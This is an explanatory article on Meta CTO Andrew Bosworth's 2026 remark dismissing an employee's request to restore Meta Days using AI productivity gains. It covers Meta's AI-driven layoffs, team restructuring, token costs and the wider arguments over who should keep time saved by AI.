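# Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth's "very dumb" remark and the dispute over time saved by AI

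## What Bosworth said about vacation, and what he was asked

In July 2026 Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer (CTO), told employees to stop asking about Meta Days, a cancelled programme that had given them a few extra days off. An employee had asked whether productivity gains from artificial intelligence could bring the programme back. Bosworth called this "very dumb" and said he hoped people would put their extra time into building more for users. The exchange became news in August, and reporters treated it as an example of a broader question about who gets the time saved when AI lets someone finish the same work in fewer hours.

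Meta is the parent company of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Bosworth ("Boz" to colleagues) joined in 2006, when the company was still called Facebook, according to IBTimes UK's *'The Vibes Are Off'*, and he speaks to staff at internal sessions named "Tuesdays with Boz". In Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth About Orion and Reality Labs*, he recalled studying computer science at Harvard and, in his senior year, teaching Mark Zuckerberg, then a sophomore and now Meta's chief executive, in a section of an introductory AI course.

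Bosworth was impatient with staff benefits before this dispute. *Meta’s CTO bemoans the company’s philanthropy and perks as distractions* (Williams, 2023) describes a post on his personal blog in which he looked back fondly on the start-up years, when time and resources were scarce, and argued that perks and philanthropy can "create drag". His answer in 2026 therefore probably reflects a settled view of perks as much as his views on AI.

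### The exchange in July

Spider's Web's *Koniec bajania o czasie zaoszczędzonym przez AI. Masz pracować jeszcze więcej* (2026), a Polish report, dates the internal question-and-answer session to early July. The employee's question is available only in paraphrase. According to The Next Web's *Meta’s CTO told employees to stop asking for more time off* (2026), the employee asked whether Meta could use its AI gains to bring back Meta Days, and TechSpot's version is much the same. In both, the employee asks only about that programme, not about a shorter week.

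Bosworth began his reply, "Stop asking about Meta Days. It's very dumb." He hoped people would instead use "our extra time" to "do even more and cooler stuff for the users". TechRadar's *Meta chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth says AI productivity gains should now …* includes his reason, that billions of people use Meta's products every day. He gave himself as an example, saying that when he gets an extra hour, he puts it into that work.

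Bosworth then told the employee to go home and describe a person who asks for extra vacation at every chance to talk to the boss. "Ask your parents what they think of that as a career strategy," he said. He later apologised for coming down "too hard" on the employee and said the question may have been "tongue-in-cheek". It is unclear whether he apologised in the same session or afterwards. In every version of the story, he applied "tongue-in-cheek" to the employee's question. TechSpot, however, compared the phrase to adding "jk" to the end of an insulting message, as though Bosworth were passing off his own reply as a joke.

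All of this comes from one report by Business Insider, an American news site, which relied on three people who were on the call. The other outlets copied its quotations, so their agreement on the wording is not extra confirmation. Three witnesses are decent support for a few short sentences, and it would be odd for all three to make up an apology for being too hard. But no recording appears to be public. Meta has neither confirmed nor disputed the quotations in any of this coverage. TechRadar wrote that the company had yet to comment, and Spider's Web wrote that it had declined Business Insider's request for comment.

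Without a recording, the tone of the meeting is mostly guesswork. TechRadar called the session "heated", and TechSpot described Bosworth as "seemingly frothing at the mouth", but neither outlet claimed to have heard him. His quoted words deserve much more trust than these descriptions of the tone.

The coverage came about a month after the session. The Next Web published its article on 8 August and Spider's Web on 10 August, and Israeli and Indian outlets also covered the story. Bosworth had apologised for the way he made the remark before outsiders read it.

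### Meta Days, choice days and annual leave

The Verge, a technology news site, described Meta Days as extra days off from the pandemic in a July 2022 article that skimmth.is reproduces. The Independent's *‘Visibly frustrated’ Mark Zuckerberg responds to staff questions about extra vacation days* traces the time off to March 2020, when the company wanted to lift morale as the world shut down. Republic World's *Mark Zuckerberg 'frustrated' with staff over queries about Meta's vacation options*, a weaker source, puts the start at the end of 2020, with extensions into 2021 and 2022. The name must be later than either date, since Facebook only became Meta in October 2021. An informal grant of time off in the first lockdown may have later become a regular benefit, with each outlet dating a different stage.

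The end of Meta Days is much better documented, because The Verge had a recording. On 30 June 2022 Zuckerberg took questions from the whole company. Ali (2022), in *Meta Is In Survivor Mode*, noted that the first was about Meta Days. Gary, an employee from Chicago, asked in a prerecorded message whether they would continue in 2023. Zuckerberg had just told staff to expect one of the worst downturns in recent history, and he had already frozen hiring in many areas. Visibly frustrated, he answered that given his tone so far, staff could probably imagine his reaction. Meta discontinued Meta Days at the end of 2022.

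The number of days the programme gave is unknown. The Next Web and TechSpot say "a few", and none of the reports from 2022 gives a number. TechRadar says workers could apply for more vacation, which sounds different from a fixed allotment.

In place of Meta Days, the company now offers two "choice days", which employees can take whenever they like, on top of four weeks of annual leave and public holidays. Built In NYC's *Meta Benefits Overview* puts annual leave at 21 paid days for someone on a 40-hour week, and lists 12 paid holidays. If the 21 days do not already include the choice days, a full-time employee gets 35 paid weekdays off a year. Employees at the July session already had paid vacation, which makes Bosworth's irritation easier to understand.

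The company gave different reasons for its two refusals. Zuckerberg turned Gary down when business was going badly and everybody had to work harder. When an employee asked again four years later, pointing to a gain, Bosworth answered that the gain should go into products. An employee who heard both answers could fairly wonder what state of the business would bring the vacation days back, though Bosworth could fairly say that the company had settled the matter in 2022.

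### What "very dumb" referred to, and how the press took it

This history helps explain "very dumb," the phrase that drew attention to the story. On its own, "It's very dumb" could refer to the asking, to Meta Days themselves, or to wanting time off at all. The rest of the reply points to the asking. "Stop" implies that the question keeps coming up, and the line about parents mocks a habit of raising days off with the boss at every opportunity. Bosworth was calling it foolish to keep asking an executive for this. That was rude to the person who had just asked, but it is a narrower claim than several outlets reported.

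TechRadar strayed furthest from the quotation. A summary line at the top of its article says Bosworth called the employees themselves "very dumb", which the body of the article contradicts. TechSpot's headline, *Meta CTO says employees should use AI productivity gains to do more …*, applies the insult to the request for extra days off. Spider's Web says in its opening summary that he called the idea of extra days off very stupid, though further down it correctly says he was describing the question. The headline from the Israeli site Walla, *עובד במטא שאל אם AI יאפשר לעבוד פחות. ה-CTO* (2026), also changes the question. In its version, an employee asks whether AI will make it possible to work less, and the CTO replies that this is a stupid question. A German headline, *Hört auf, nach freien Tagen zu fragen* (2026), leaves out Meta Days and says staff were told to stop asking for days off.

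These slips matter less because Bosworth went on to speak generally. His hope about "our extra time" covers any hour that AI frees, whether or not someone wants it back as a Meta Day. Headlines were right that he preferred more work to more time off. But he was expressing a hope, and none of the reports mentions him announcing a rule, setting a target or asking anyone to work longer than before.

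Most of the writing about the remark was hostile, and some of it was gleeful. TechSpot called the opinion "Victorian workhouse-style" and sarcastically congratulated Bosworth on not having the employee flogged. Spider's Web ran a headline declaring an end to fairy tales about the time AI saves. The Next Web summed up his view as "more output, same hours, no extra days". It also noted that Meta had cut 8,000 jobs in May and that Bosworth has stock options worth up to $921 million if Meta reaches a valuation of $9 trillion by 2031. The options have no bearing on whether he is right about the products, but they make what he does with an extra hour a poor guide to what others would do, since few employees stand to gain as much from working it.

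Several writers moved quickly from Meta to the general question of who should benefit from time saved by technology. Sify's *Meta CTO has stated that increased productivity due to AI should result …* asked whether a saved hour of work should benefit the employee or the employer, and argued that labour law should address the issue. TechSpot recalled Senator Bernie Sanders telling the podcaster Joe Rogan that saved time should go back to workers. Both TechSpot and TechRadar cited a recent remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that people love working too much to do less of it. Readers disagreed more than the journalists did. Under TechSpot's article, one commenter likened Bosworth's rhetoric to that of the National Socialists, and another replied that well-paid, voluntary desk work at Meta is about as far from slavery as employment gets. Apart from quoting Bosworth, the articles said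 little about why a company might reasonably want the saved hours.

### Productivity, saved time and three uses of a gain

The employee asked about productivity, but Bosworth's answer was about an extra hour, which is a related but different quantity. Productivity is output per hour worked. Saved time is the time a worker no longer needs for the same tasks because AI does part of them.

Suppose a job that took 40 hours a week now takes 36. That saves four hours, or 10% of the week, and raises productivity by about 11%, because the same output now takes fewer hours (40 / 36 = 1.11). The employer decides separately what to do with the gain. Total output is the number of workers times the hours each one works times productivity, so when productivity rises by 11%, at least one of output, the number of workers and hours per worker must also change. The table shows a team of 100 people, with output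 and cost both starting at 100. It assumes that weekly pay per person stays the same and leaves out the cost of the AI.

| | Workers | Hours each per week | Output | Labour cost per unit of output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 100 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| More output | 100 | 40 | 111 | 90 |
| Time off | 100 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| Fewer workers | 90 | 40 | 100 | 90 |

An employer can mix these. A 38-hour week, for example, gives each person two hours back and still raises output by nearly 6%.

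Much of the disagreement comes down to the last column. Making more with the same staff and making the same with fewer staff both cut the labour cost of each unit by a tenth. Time off at full pay leaves that cost unchanged, and the workers receive the whole gain as hours. An employer who looks only at this column will never choose time off, so the case for it has to rest on something else, such as better work from rested people, lower turnover, or a view about what the company owes its staff. The extra 11% in the "more output" row is worth having only if there is demand for it.

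Bosworth's hope belongs in the "more output" row. The employee was asking for a small amount of time off. If Meta Days came to three days a year (a figure chosen only for illustration), they would take up 24 working hours per person. Someone who saves four hours a week would save that much time in six weeks, and could spend the time saved during the rest of the year on products. Four hours may be too high an estimate. Sify cites a 2025 analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in which workers who use generative AI reported saving 5.4% of their hours, or about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. At that rate, saving 24 hours would take about 11 weeks.

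The example also assumes that somebody decides how the four saved hours are used. If nobody does, the worker may stay at the desk for 40 hours, produce as much as before, and spend the saved time on longer breaks or on checking things twice. The tool has still saved time, but measured productivity doesn't change because output and recorded hours stay the same.

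## Job cuts, reassignments and morale at Meta in 2026

The employee asked about Meta Days roughly six weeks after Meta laid off a tenth of its staff. Bosworth led the company's AI overhaul, so he was a natural person to ask about its gains. People in the session knew about the layoffs, reassignments and tracking software from experience, but they probably did not know how much further the planning had gone. Katie Paul of Reuters reported on that planning on 26 August in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), more than two weeks after the vacation exchange became news.

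### Project OT

In January, Zuckerberg and his senior executives drew up Project OT, short for "Organization Transformation", at their annual retreat at his compound in Hawaii. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as writing and testing code with little human direction, would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller groups of people would supervise the agents. Two people familiar with the project told Reuters that executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%. A human resources executive projected a reduction at least as big as the one three years earlier, when Meta cut about 25% of its staff. The plan called for two waves of layoffs, in May and November, as well as closing open positions and pushing out people Meta considered poor performers.

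This was a very large-scale example of one of the three uses of a productivity gain, keeping output steady with fewer workers. A team that loses 60% of its people needs everyone who stays to produce two and a half times as much per hour, unless they work longer hours or the team drops some of its work.

The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* describes an internal post, the "AI-Native Playbook", under which "pods" of three to five people would replace product teams that each had 10 to 20 specialists. Engineers, designers and product managers would all have the title "builder". Meta would remove layers of middle management, and each unit head would oversee 30 to 50 people. Executives had borrowed some of these ideas from startups in Asia, which chief data officer Alex Schultz and head of product Naomi Gleit visited in 2025. Meta tried out pods in February, according to Gergely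 Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, and at least 11 units had them by June.

Pods also make it harder to take time off. Orosz, in *The Pulse*, imagined a team with one person on vacation, another sick and a third at an appointment they cannot reschedule. A team of 10 to 20 would carry on mostly as usual, but a pod of five would be down to two. He also said a healthy on-call rota, in which members take turns responding to failures, needs at least six engineers. To give people in pods more days off, Meta would need to arrange cover from outside the pod or accept slower work.

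Meta confirmed to Reuters that Project OT existed, that it had two waves and that some scenarios reached 60%. It described the project as a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move staff into priority work such as producing training data for its AI models. The company said the 60% figure applied only to certain teams and excluded several major units, and that the scenarios always included moving people to other jobs instead of laying them off. It said "it was never assumed we would" go ahead with all the scenarios. It also said it never intended to cut 60% of its whole workforce, though Reuters had not reported that it did.

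The two accounts agree on most of the facts but differ on how close the largest cuts came to happening, and the published evidence doesn't settle that. The human resources projection suggests that somebody was preparing for very large staff losses, though companies draw up scenarios they never use. Meta said leaders cancelled the second wave before working out how many people would go. Orosz suspects that the plan was to lay off 30–40% of the company, a figure that doesn't come from the documents.

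### From the first reports to the layoffs of 20 May

Employees first heard of large cuts from the press. On 13 March Reuters reported that layoffs could affect 20% or more of the workforce, and Meta dismissed the report as "speculative". According to SiliconANGLE's summary of the report, *Meta could layoff 20% of its staff* (2026), the cuts would offset the cost of AI infrastructure and prepare for AI to do more of the company's work. Meanwhile, executives gave senior managers talking points to prepare staff for roles that would "evolve". In March Meta also set up Applied AI, a division of roughly 6,500 engineers and product managers, according to *Meta executive admits atrocious AI rollout*.

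In April Meta announced in an internal memo that it would lay off about 10% of its staff in May. Reuters reported that month that the company planned further cuts later in the year. Employees who followed the news could expect a second round but could not tell how large it might be.

On the night of 19 May, Zuckerberg called off planning for the November wave, but the first wave went ahead the next day. Meta spokesperson Erica Sackin confirmed to NPR that the company had notified the roughly 8,000 people affected. An unnamed source in NPR's *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (2026) said another 7,000 were moving to AI projects. Sackin would not say which teams were growing or shrinking. Meta had 78,865 employees at the end of 2025, so by these figures nearly one in five lost their jobs or were reassigned in the same week.

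Business Insider examined company filings that listed the jobs of 4,665 of the people Meta laid off, mainly around its California headquarters and Seattle. More than 1,400 of them were managers, and almost half of those managed software engineers, according to 环球网's *Meta 裁员 8000 人，开发岗、管理岗成“重灾区”* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report. Nearly 1,000 were software engineers without management duties. The list also included 419 data scientists and 301 product managers, but fewer than 100 people in marketing and fewer than 50 in sales. The filings leave out more than 3,000 other people who lost their jobs, and their mix of roles may be different.

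Meta (2026) reported 75,472 employees at 30 June in its second-quarter results, including roughly 8,000 people it had laid off, most of whom would leave the count by the end of September. Without them, the company had about 67,500 employees, 14% fewer than in December. The layoffs account for about 8,000 of the 11,400 fall in headcount, and the rest came from other departures exceeding new hires. Severance cost $1.18 billion, or about $147,000 for each person laid off.

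Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg cancelled the second wave, but some coverage gives a reason anyway. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, a Cypriot summary of the investigation, opens by saying that employee backlash and disappointing AI results led him to drop it, but ends by reporting that Reuters could not determine the cause. The Next Web also gives an unconfirmed reason. Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* says only that weak results may have been one reason. Staff were in open revolt by 19 May, and some investors were questioning Meta's spending on AI, but nobody has shown which of these pressures, if any, changed his mind.

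### Tracking software and training work

Meta also required tracking software on its US employees' computers, recording keystrokes and mouse movements so that AI agents could learn to use a computer as a person does. At the same time, Meta had reassigned engineers to write software puzzles as training data, work that many of them called rote in internal posts. Orosz estimates that infrastructure and product teams lost 20–30% of their engineers to such reassignments, including some who knew things about a system that nobody else did.

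Many employees concluded that they were training their own replacements. They filled the internal network with complaints and answered executives' posts with pictures of elephants, and some confronted Bosworth directly. Labour organising also grew. The employees' conclusion was reasonable even given the little they knew in the spring, because Meta was laying people off while recording how employees worked to teach agents to do similar work. The August investigation strengthened that conclusion, because Project OT had called for agents to take over much of those employees' work. But Meta moved thousands of people into other jobs, so it did not necessarily intend to dismiss everyone whose work it recorded.

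Meta first responded by loosening the rules. By 4 June staff could ask for half-hour breaks from tracking or a permanent exemption. Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, doubted that the company would grant every request. Meta paused the whole programme later in June.

### Morale and the promises of June

At a "Tuesdays with Boz" session on 2 June, Bosworth called morale "maybe not the worst it's ever been in 20 years here", but "definitely up there". He compared the mood to the period after the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal, when the public learned that a political consultancy had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users. The quotations, published in The Dallas Express' *Meta CTO Admits Morale Near Worst In 20 Years* (2026), come from people on the call who spoke to Business Insider.

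On 12 June Reuters reported on a memo in which Zuckerberg admitted making mistakes in the AI reorganisation and said he expected to make more. Paul and Babu (2026), in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Made 'Mstakes' in AI Workforce Shift*, quote him as saying that new AI roles let Meta shrink teams knowing it could "transfer some people back" if it had cut too many. The layoffs were harder to reverse. He promised to look for new roles for people reassigned to train AI models and to reduce the number of people reporting to each manager, which had reportedly reached 50 in Applied AI. He also promised bigger budgets for offsites and company events, and a large hackathon in July.

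Bosworth followed with his own memo on 15 June, which the magazine Wired obtained. He wrote that leaders had done "an atrocious job explaining the vision" for Applied AI. He apologised for the explanation, but the company largely stood by the reorganisation, as Tech Brew's *Meta's move-fast-and-break-morale era* noted. Bosworth promised to limit managers to about 20 direct reports and to give reassigned staff more freedom to apply for other jobs in the company. He also offered more money for snacks, travel and events.

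The perks are a little surprising from someone who had complained on his blog three years earlier that perks create drag. In June, Meta paid for food and social events and let some reassigned engineers return to their old teams, but the coverage of the two memos mentions no extra days off. An employee could easily have taken the new budgets as a sign that the company was open to requests. Asking for Meta Days a few weeks later was still optimistic, given Zuckerberg's answer in 2022, but it was less strange than Bosworth made it sound in his reply.

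Favourable sentiment in Meta's internal half-year Pulse survey fell from 74% to 55%, according to the Reuters investigation. The 19-point fall is large and fits what Bosworth had said about morale. But the layoffs, the reassignments and the tracking all came within a few months, so the survey cannot show how much each contributed. Some of the drop may also come from people who moved to a neutral answer.

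Staff still had reason to worry about their jobs. Zuckerberg wrote after the May cuts that he expected no more "company-wide layoffs" in 2026, and he repeated this in the June memo, adding that he didn't want to overpromise. The Next Web calls this a promise, which is stronger than what he wrote. Engadget reported that employees noticed the wording still allowed Meta to cut single teams in 2026 or lay off people across the company in 2027. A worker who tells the boss that AI is saving a lot of time therefore risks the boss concluding that the team needs fewer people.

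### From July to the end of the year

In July Zuckerberg told a town hall that progress in AI agents "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected" over at least the previous four months, though he still expected benefits within three to six months. In June Bosworth had published internal figures that showed a much larger rise in code changes than in new features for users. Both cast doubt on the employee's premise that AI had already produced gains for Meta to share. Bosworth could have answered that the gains were still too small, but in the quotations that reached the press he assumed that AI was saving time and said how he hoped that time would be used.

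By the end of August, Reuters had reported that Meta executives spent part of the year planning to do much of the company's existing work with far fewer people. Earlier that month, outsiders could still take Bosworth's hope of building more for users as a fair description of Meta's plans for AI. The two aims can coexist, since a company can shrink some teams and use the money or people to build more elsewhere, and Meta says it moved thousands of employees into priority work. But the hope that staff will build more with their extra time is less reassuring when Meta had also considered needing fewer of them. Bosworth made his remark well over a month before the investigation was published, so it cannot have been a response to the published report.

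Meta has since advertised that it is "betting on people". Zuckerberg also published an essay of about 6,500 words in which he predicts plenty of jobs overall but acknowledges that "company sizes may shrink". Twenty-six employees have sued Meta, alleging that its AI systems targeted workers on medical leave in the May layoffs. Meta has said that people, not AI, decide performance ratings and promotions, but this does not directly answer the allegation about layoffs.

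In September Meta began to reverse part of the flat structure. It asked some former managers in Applied AI to become managers again, according to *Meta Asks Some AI Employees To Become Managers Again In New Reorganization* (dpa-AFX, 2026) and *Meta is begging some employees to step up and become managers again* (Hale, 2026). The change fits Bosworth's June limit on direct reports. A division of 6,500 people needs about 130 managers at 50 reports each and 325 at 20 each, before counting the managers above them. Meta's layoffs of more than 1,400 managers in May contributed to the shortage.

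Little has been reported about staffing at Meta after September. With its October results, Meta announced a plan to move investment from Reality Labs, its loss-making virtual reality business, into AI. Coverage of the results gives no number of jobs affected and mentions no change to leave, though earnings reports rarely cover leave. There is no sign that Meta Days have returned.

### What Meta spent on AI infrastructure

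Reports give different totals for Meta's AI spending because some figures cover a quarter and others the whole year, and because the company raised its forecast in April and the bottom of the range again in July and October. The main figures, shown in the table, cover all of Meta's capital spending, which in 2026 went largely into AI chips and data centres.

| Date of figure | Period covered | Capital spending |
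| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2026 | All of 2026, forecast | $125–145 billion |
| 29 July 2026 | April to June, actual | $31.1 billion |
| 29 July 2026 | All of 2026, forecast | $130–145 billion |
| 21 October 2026 | July to September, actual | $34.9 billion |
| 21 October 2026 | All of 2026, forecast | $135–145 billion |

The "at least $130 billion" reported in August is the bottom of the July forecast. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) gives the October figures and cites an analyst's estimate that spending in 2026 would be almost double that of 2025. Meta's accounts imply another $19.8 billion for January to March, which brings the first nine months to about $86 billion. To reach even the bottom of its latest forecast, Meta would have to spend about $49 billion between October and December, far more than in any earlier quarter of the year.

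In the quarter that ended just before the employee's question, Meta's revenue rose 28% from a year earlier to $60.8 billion. Operating income fell 8%, but it would have risen about 9% without severance and $2.4 billion in legal charges. The business was growing quickly, unlike in 2022, when Zuckerberg refused to continue Meta Days in a downturn.

However, Meta had little cash to spare. It took in $31.9 billion from operations that quarter and had $784 million left after capital spending, down from $8.5 billion a year earlier. In the next quarter it spent $2.1 billion more than it took in. This explains layoffs better than it explains refusing days off, because a layoff removes a salary, while an extra day off for a salaried employee adds almost nothing to the payroll. Meta mainly loses the work the employee would have done that day.

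## The case for putting saved time into more products

Bosworth gave the employee only a brief argument, about the billions of people who use Meta's products. He has said much more about effort, perks and products elsewhere, and the heads of Nvidia and OpenAI have argued similarly since 2025. Taken together, and with a few added steps that none of them stated, their remarks make a better case than the one the press reported in August.

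### More useful work than hours to do it

Bosworth's own argument rests on scale. Meta is far from running out of useful work, and a small improvement to one of its products reaches an enormous number of people. Suppose an engineer saves four hours a week for 50 weeks and spends those 200 hours on a change that saves a billion users ten seconds each. The users would save about 2.8 million hours in total. Taking the 200 hours as five extra weeks off would do the engineer a lot of good, but probably less than the change would do for users.

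Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, makes a similar argument. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI will ‘probably’ bring 4-day work weeks*, quotes him as saying that most companies have "more ideas than we know what to pursue", and that higher productivity lets companies pursue more of these ideas. In November 2025 he told an investment forum in Washington that people whose work became easier would have more time for their ideas. Fortune (2025) took this to mean that workers shouldn't expect more vacation.

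Bosworth's 2023 blog post helps explain why he would resist even a few days off. He accepted that each departure from a company's core work, such as a perk or a charity programme, might be worthwhile on its own. But Williams quotes him as writing that a company collects hundreds of them, and that together they take enough people and money to "outweigh the core and create drag". Meta Days fit this pattern. At three days a year, the illustrative figure used earlier, each employee would work about 1.2% less of a 2,080-hour year. Across roughly 67,500 employees, that comes to 1.6 million hours, or the work of about 780 people.

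The same post also contains a good objection to building "even more" for users. Bosworth counted niche product features among the sources of drag, because features that each please some users can together make the product cluttered and slow. An engineer with a free hour could easily add another. The ten-second example also applies to harmful changes, since one that wastes ten seconds for each of a billion people wastes 2.8 million hours in total. Bosworth's figures from June showed code changes rising much faster than new features.

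Bosworth admits that it is hard to make something people want. In *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (2026), a transcript of his July interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, he described building an AI agent on WhatsApp for himself and his wife, who never uses it. He said AI for daily life "doesn't create enough value, and is too fussy".

Bosworth can reply that this is a reason to put in more hours, since somebody has to make the tools less fussy, and that saved time can go into removing bad features as well as adding new ones. He can also point out that early complaints are a poor guide. On *Lenny's Podcast* he recalled that users were outraged by News Feed, one of his first projects at Facebook, while they "immediately doubled their usage". That is decent evidence that people found News Feed hard to resist, but weaker evidence that it improved their lives, because people can spend time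 on things they regret.

The value of a saved hour depends heavily on someone choosing a good project for it, and many workers don't have one ready. According to Fortune (2026), the consultancy BCG surveyed nearly 12,000 frontline employees and named uncertainty about how to use saved time as a major reason AI was not raising productivity.

Unfinished work also doesn't rule out shorter hours. Employers still had useful work to do when they moved from six- or seven-day weeks to five, a change Huang mentioned in the same 2025 interview. He expects people to be busier but also thinks four-day weeks are "probably" coming, and Gizmodo quotes him as "hopeful for that day too". Gizmodo accused him of trying to have it both ways, but the two predictions are compatible if people do more in fewer days. The argument that the gains are still too small to allow shorter hours is a better defense of Bosworth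 than the argument that there is always more to build.

### Who pays for the hours and the AI

An employer pays for a week of someone's time and, increasingly, for the AI that person uses. If AI shortens the work and the employee goes home early on full pay, the employer has paid for both the tool and the freed hours but received no extra work.

Bosworth has come close to this argument when talking about tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies charge for their models. Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, quotes him as saying that his best engineer spends the equivalent of his salary on tokens but is "5x to 10x more productive". "It's like, this is easy money," he said. "Keep doing it. No limit." If the engineer costs twice as much and produces five to ten times as much, each unit of output costs 20% to 40% as much as before, but only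 as long as the engineer keeps producing at that rate. Scott Wu, who runs the AI coding company Cognition, applied the same test when he told Fortune that expensive chips are worth it if engineers can "ship three times more".

Most people's gains are far smaller than those of Bosworth's best engineer, so the price of the tools matters more. In the earlier example of a team that needs 36 hours to do 40 hours' work, suppose AI adds 5% to the cost of employing each person. With labour cost per unit starting at 100:

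| Hours each per week | Output | Cost per unit, including AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 111 | 94.5 |
| 38 | 106 | 99.5 |
| 36 | 100 | 105 |

Giving back all the saved time now makes each unit cost more than it did before anyone used AI, while giving back half keeps the cost about the same.

Meta's real costs may be higher than 5%. Munis describes an employee's unofficial leaderboard that counted more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. At $5 per million tokens, the price she uses for one of Anthropic's models, that is $300 million a month, or more than $40,000 a year for each employee. Meta may pay much less per token, and heavy users account for a lot of the total. Still, the estimate is consistent with The Decoder's *Meta shifts from "tokenmaxxing" to token managing*, which reports an internal memo warning that staff use of AI was on track to cost billions in 2026. For someone who costs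 $400,000 a year to employ, $40,000 would use up nearly the whole gain in the table.

These costs strengthen the employer's claim to the saved hours, but they also cast doubt on how much the employer has gained from AI. Some of the spending bought very little, as some employees left agents running for hours to raise their totals on the leaderboard, which gave out titles such as "Token Legend". According to The State of AI, Bosworth told staff in an April memo that "nobody should be using AI tools just for the sake of using them". The Information (2026) reported that by June Meta was planning limits on token use, weeks after pushing staff to adopt AI tools.

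An employee could object that a salary pays for a job, not for a number of hours. Meta doesn't pay salaried engineers extra when a launch takes up their weekend, so it is not obvious that Meta should get the afternoon they save when a task goes quickly. The best answer is that few engineering jobs come with a fixed amount of work. Meta also keeps paying full salaries when projects run late or fail, and it needs productive weeks to make up for that. This is a fair reason for Meta to keep much of the gain, especially while it is still paying for the tools, but a weak reason to keep all of it, since three days off would use only a small part.

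### Rivals that reinvest

Suppose the staff at two companies become 11% more productive each year for three years. One company keeps everyone at 40 hours and ends up producing 37% more. The other holds output steady and cuts its week to about 29 hours. Its staff are probably happier, but users can easily switch to the better product, and the company that built it can spend the extra revenue to extend its lead. The company with the short week may eventually have to lay people off, which is worse for them than a 40-hour week.

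Bosworth didn't mention rivals in his quoted reply to the employee, but he gave a reason to take them seriously in the July interview. He said Meta rents models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for its own development work. Competitors can rent models too, so access to good AI gives no company much of a lead for long. What a company builds with it matters more. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*, that even for a company with a leading model of its own, "having that alone doesn't mean you win".

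Meta has also fallen behind before. Bosworth said the team behind Llama 3, one of Meta's AI models, had put all its research into that release and "unwittingly killed the pipeline". When Meta began building Llama 4, it lacked the exploratory work that other labs still had, and it fell behind on reasoning and other techniques.

This story counts against always answering competition by shipping more now. Llama 3 was well received, but Meta's next model suffered because of it. Bosworth blamed what the researchers worked on, however, and did not suggest that they needed more rest. Saved hours could have gone into exploratory research, which would still count as reinvestment even though users would have seen nothing new for a year or more.

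The competitive argument is strong against large cuts in hours by a single company but weak against Meta Days. With an 11% rise in productivity and three more days off, Meta would still produce almost 10% more than before, and it's hard to believe a rival would overtake it because of the difference. Bosworth could return to his point about hundreds of small perks, but then he would have to explain why this one should go when Meta had just increased its budgets for snacks and events.

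### Pay in shares

Meta, like many large technology companies, pays staff partly in shares. If employees put saved time into more work, and that work leads to better products and higher profits, the share price should rise and employees should receive part of the gain. Bosworth did not use this argument in the quoted exchange, but it is a natural one for a company like Meta.

The argument that employees gain through their shares works much better for a whole workforce than for one person. Suppose an employee holds $300,000 of shares in a company worth $1.5 trillion. If everyone's extra work raises the company's value by 5%, the employee gains $15,000. But if this employee's own extra work adds $1 million to the company's value, which would be an excellent year, their holding gains only 20 cents. An employee who cares only about that money therefore has little reason to do extra work, but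 benefits if everyone else does.

Bosworth's stock options have a $9 trillion target, so the company in this example would have to add $7.5 trillion to reach it. The Next Web says he could earn $921 million. That is about $120 for each extra $1 million if spread evenly over the rise, roughly 600 times what the employee gets. The comparison is crude, because options can pay nothing if the company misses its target, but it shows why an executive and an engineer could reach different conclusions about the same extra hour without either being lazy or greedy.

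The best defence of Bosworth's remark is that he was talking about what "we" do with "our extra time". Each employee gains very little from their own extra hour but noticeably more from everyone else's, so they can all be better off at a company where people expect one another to reinvest the time they save. Bonuses also tie pay more closely to a person's own work. In January, Meta changed its performance reviews to offer its highest performers bonuses of 200% or more, according to Munis.

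However, the employee had asked for time, and shares and bonuses provide money. Money can buy time later, through unpaid leave or an earlier retirement, but only for someone who keeps the job long enough to collect it. Employees who are laid off usually lose any shares the company has promised but not yet handed over. A promise of future gains was therefore probably worth less to the remaining staff soon after the May layoffs than it would have been a year earlier.

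### Liking the work

Some people would spend a free hour on their work even if nobody asked them to. Engineers at Meta can see a billion people use something they made, which few jobs offer, and many could find an easier job elsewhere. For them, more time to build may feel like a benefit of AI.

Bosworth admires effort, but he has not told people to work the hours he once did. On *Lenny's Podcast*, host Lenny Rachitsky reminded him that in Facebook's early years he had worked 120 hours a week and had no hobbies. Bosworth answered that it is "healthy" for people to want to throw themselves into something, but "not glamorous", and that the romantic stories mostly come from those who succeeded. In the 2023 post, he called start-up life mostly brutal and said he missed the focus but not the life itself.

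Sam Altman made a much broader claim about people and work when Ti Morse interviewed him for the Relentless podcast in *Sam Altman* (2026), an episode about how to start a startup, released on 25 July. Coverage of Bosworth repeatedly attributed to Altman the line that people "love working too much", but it seems to be a paraphrase from TechRadar's *Feeling stressed and overworked?*, which does not quote him saying it.

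According to TechSpot, Bosworth said that technology has long promised leisure but "we never get the promise of the four-hour workweek at mass scale". He doesn't expect AI to change this. People "always want more", he said, and care about how they are doing compared with others. Even after superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, he expects people to be busier than they thought they would be, and to complain about it while "secretly" being happy.

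TechRadar's headline referred to a four-day week, but Altman was talking about a four-hour one. A person can doubt that society will ever get by on four hours of work a week and still think that 32 hours, or a few more days off a year, is realistic. Altman also gave two reasons why people stay busy. If they work because they like to create and feel useful, they may not want the time back. But if they work to keep up with one another, they might all prefer to work less, provided the others did too.

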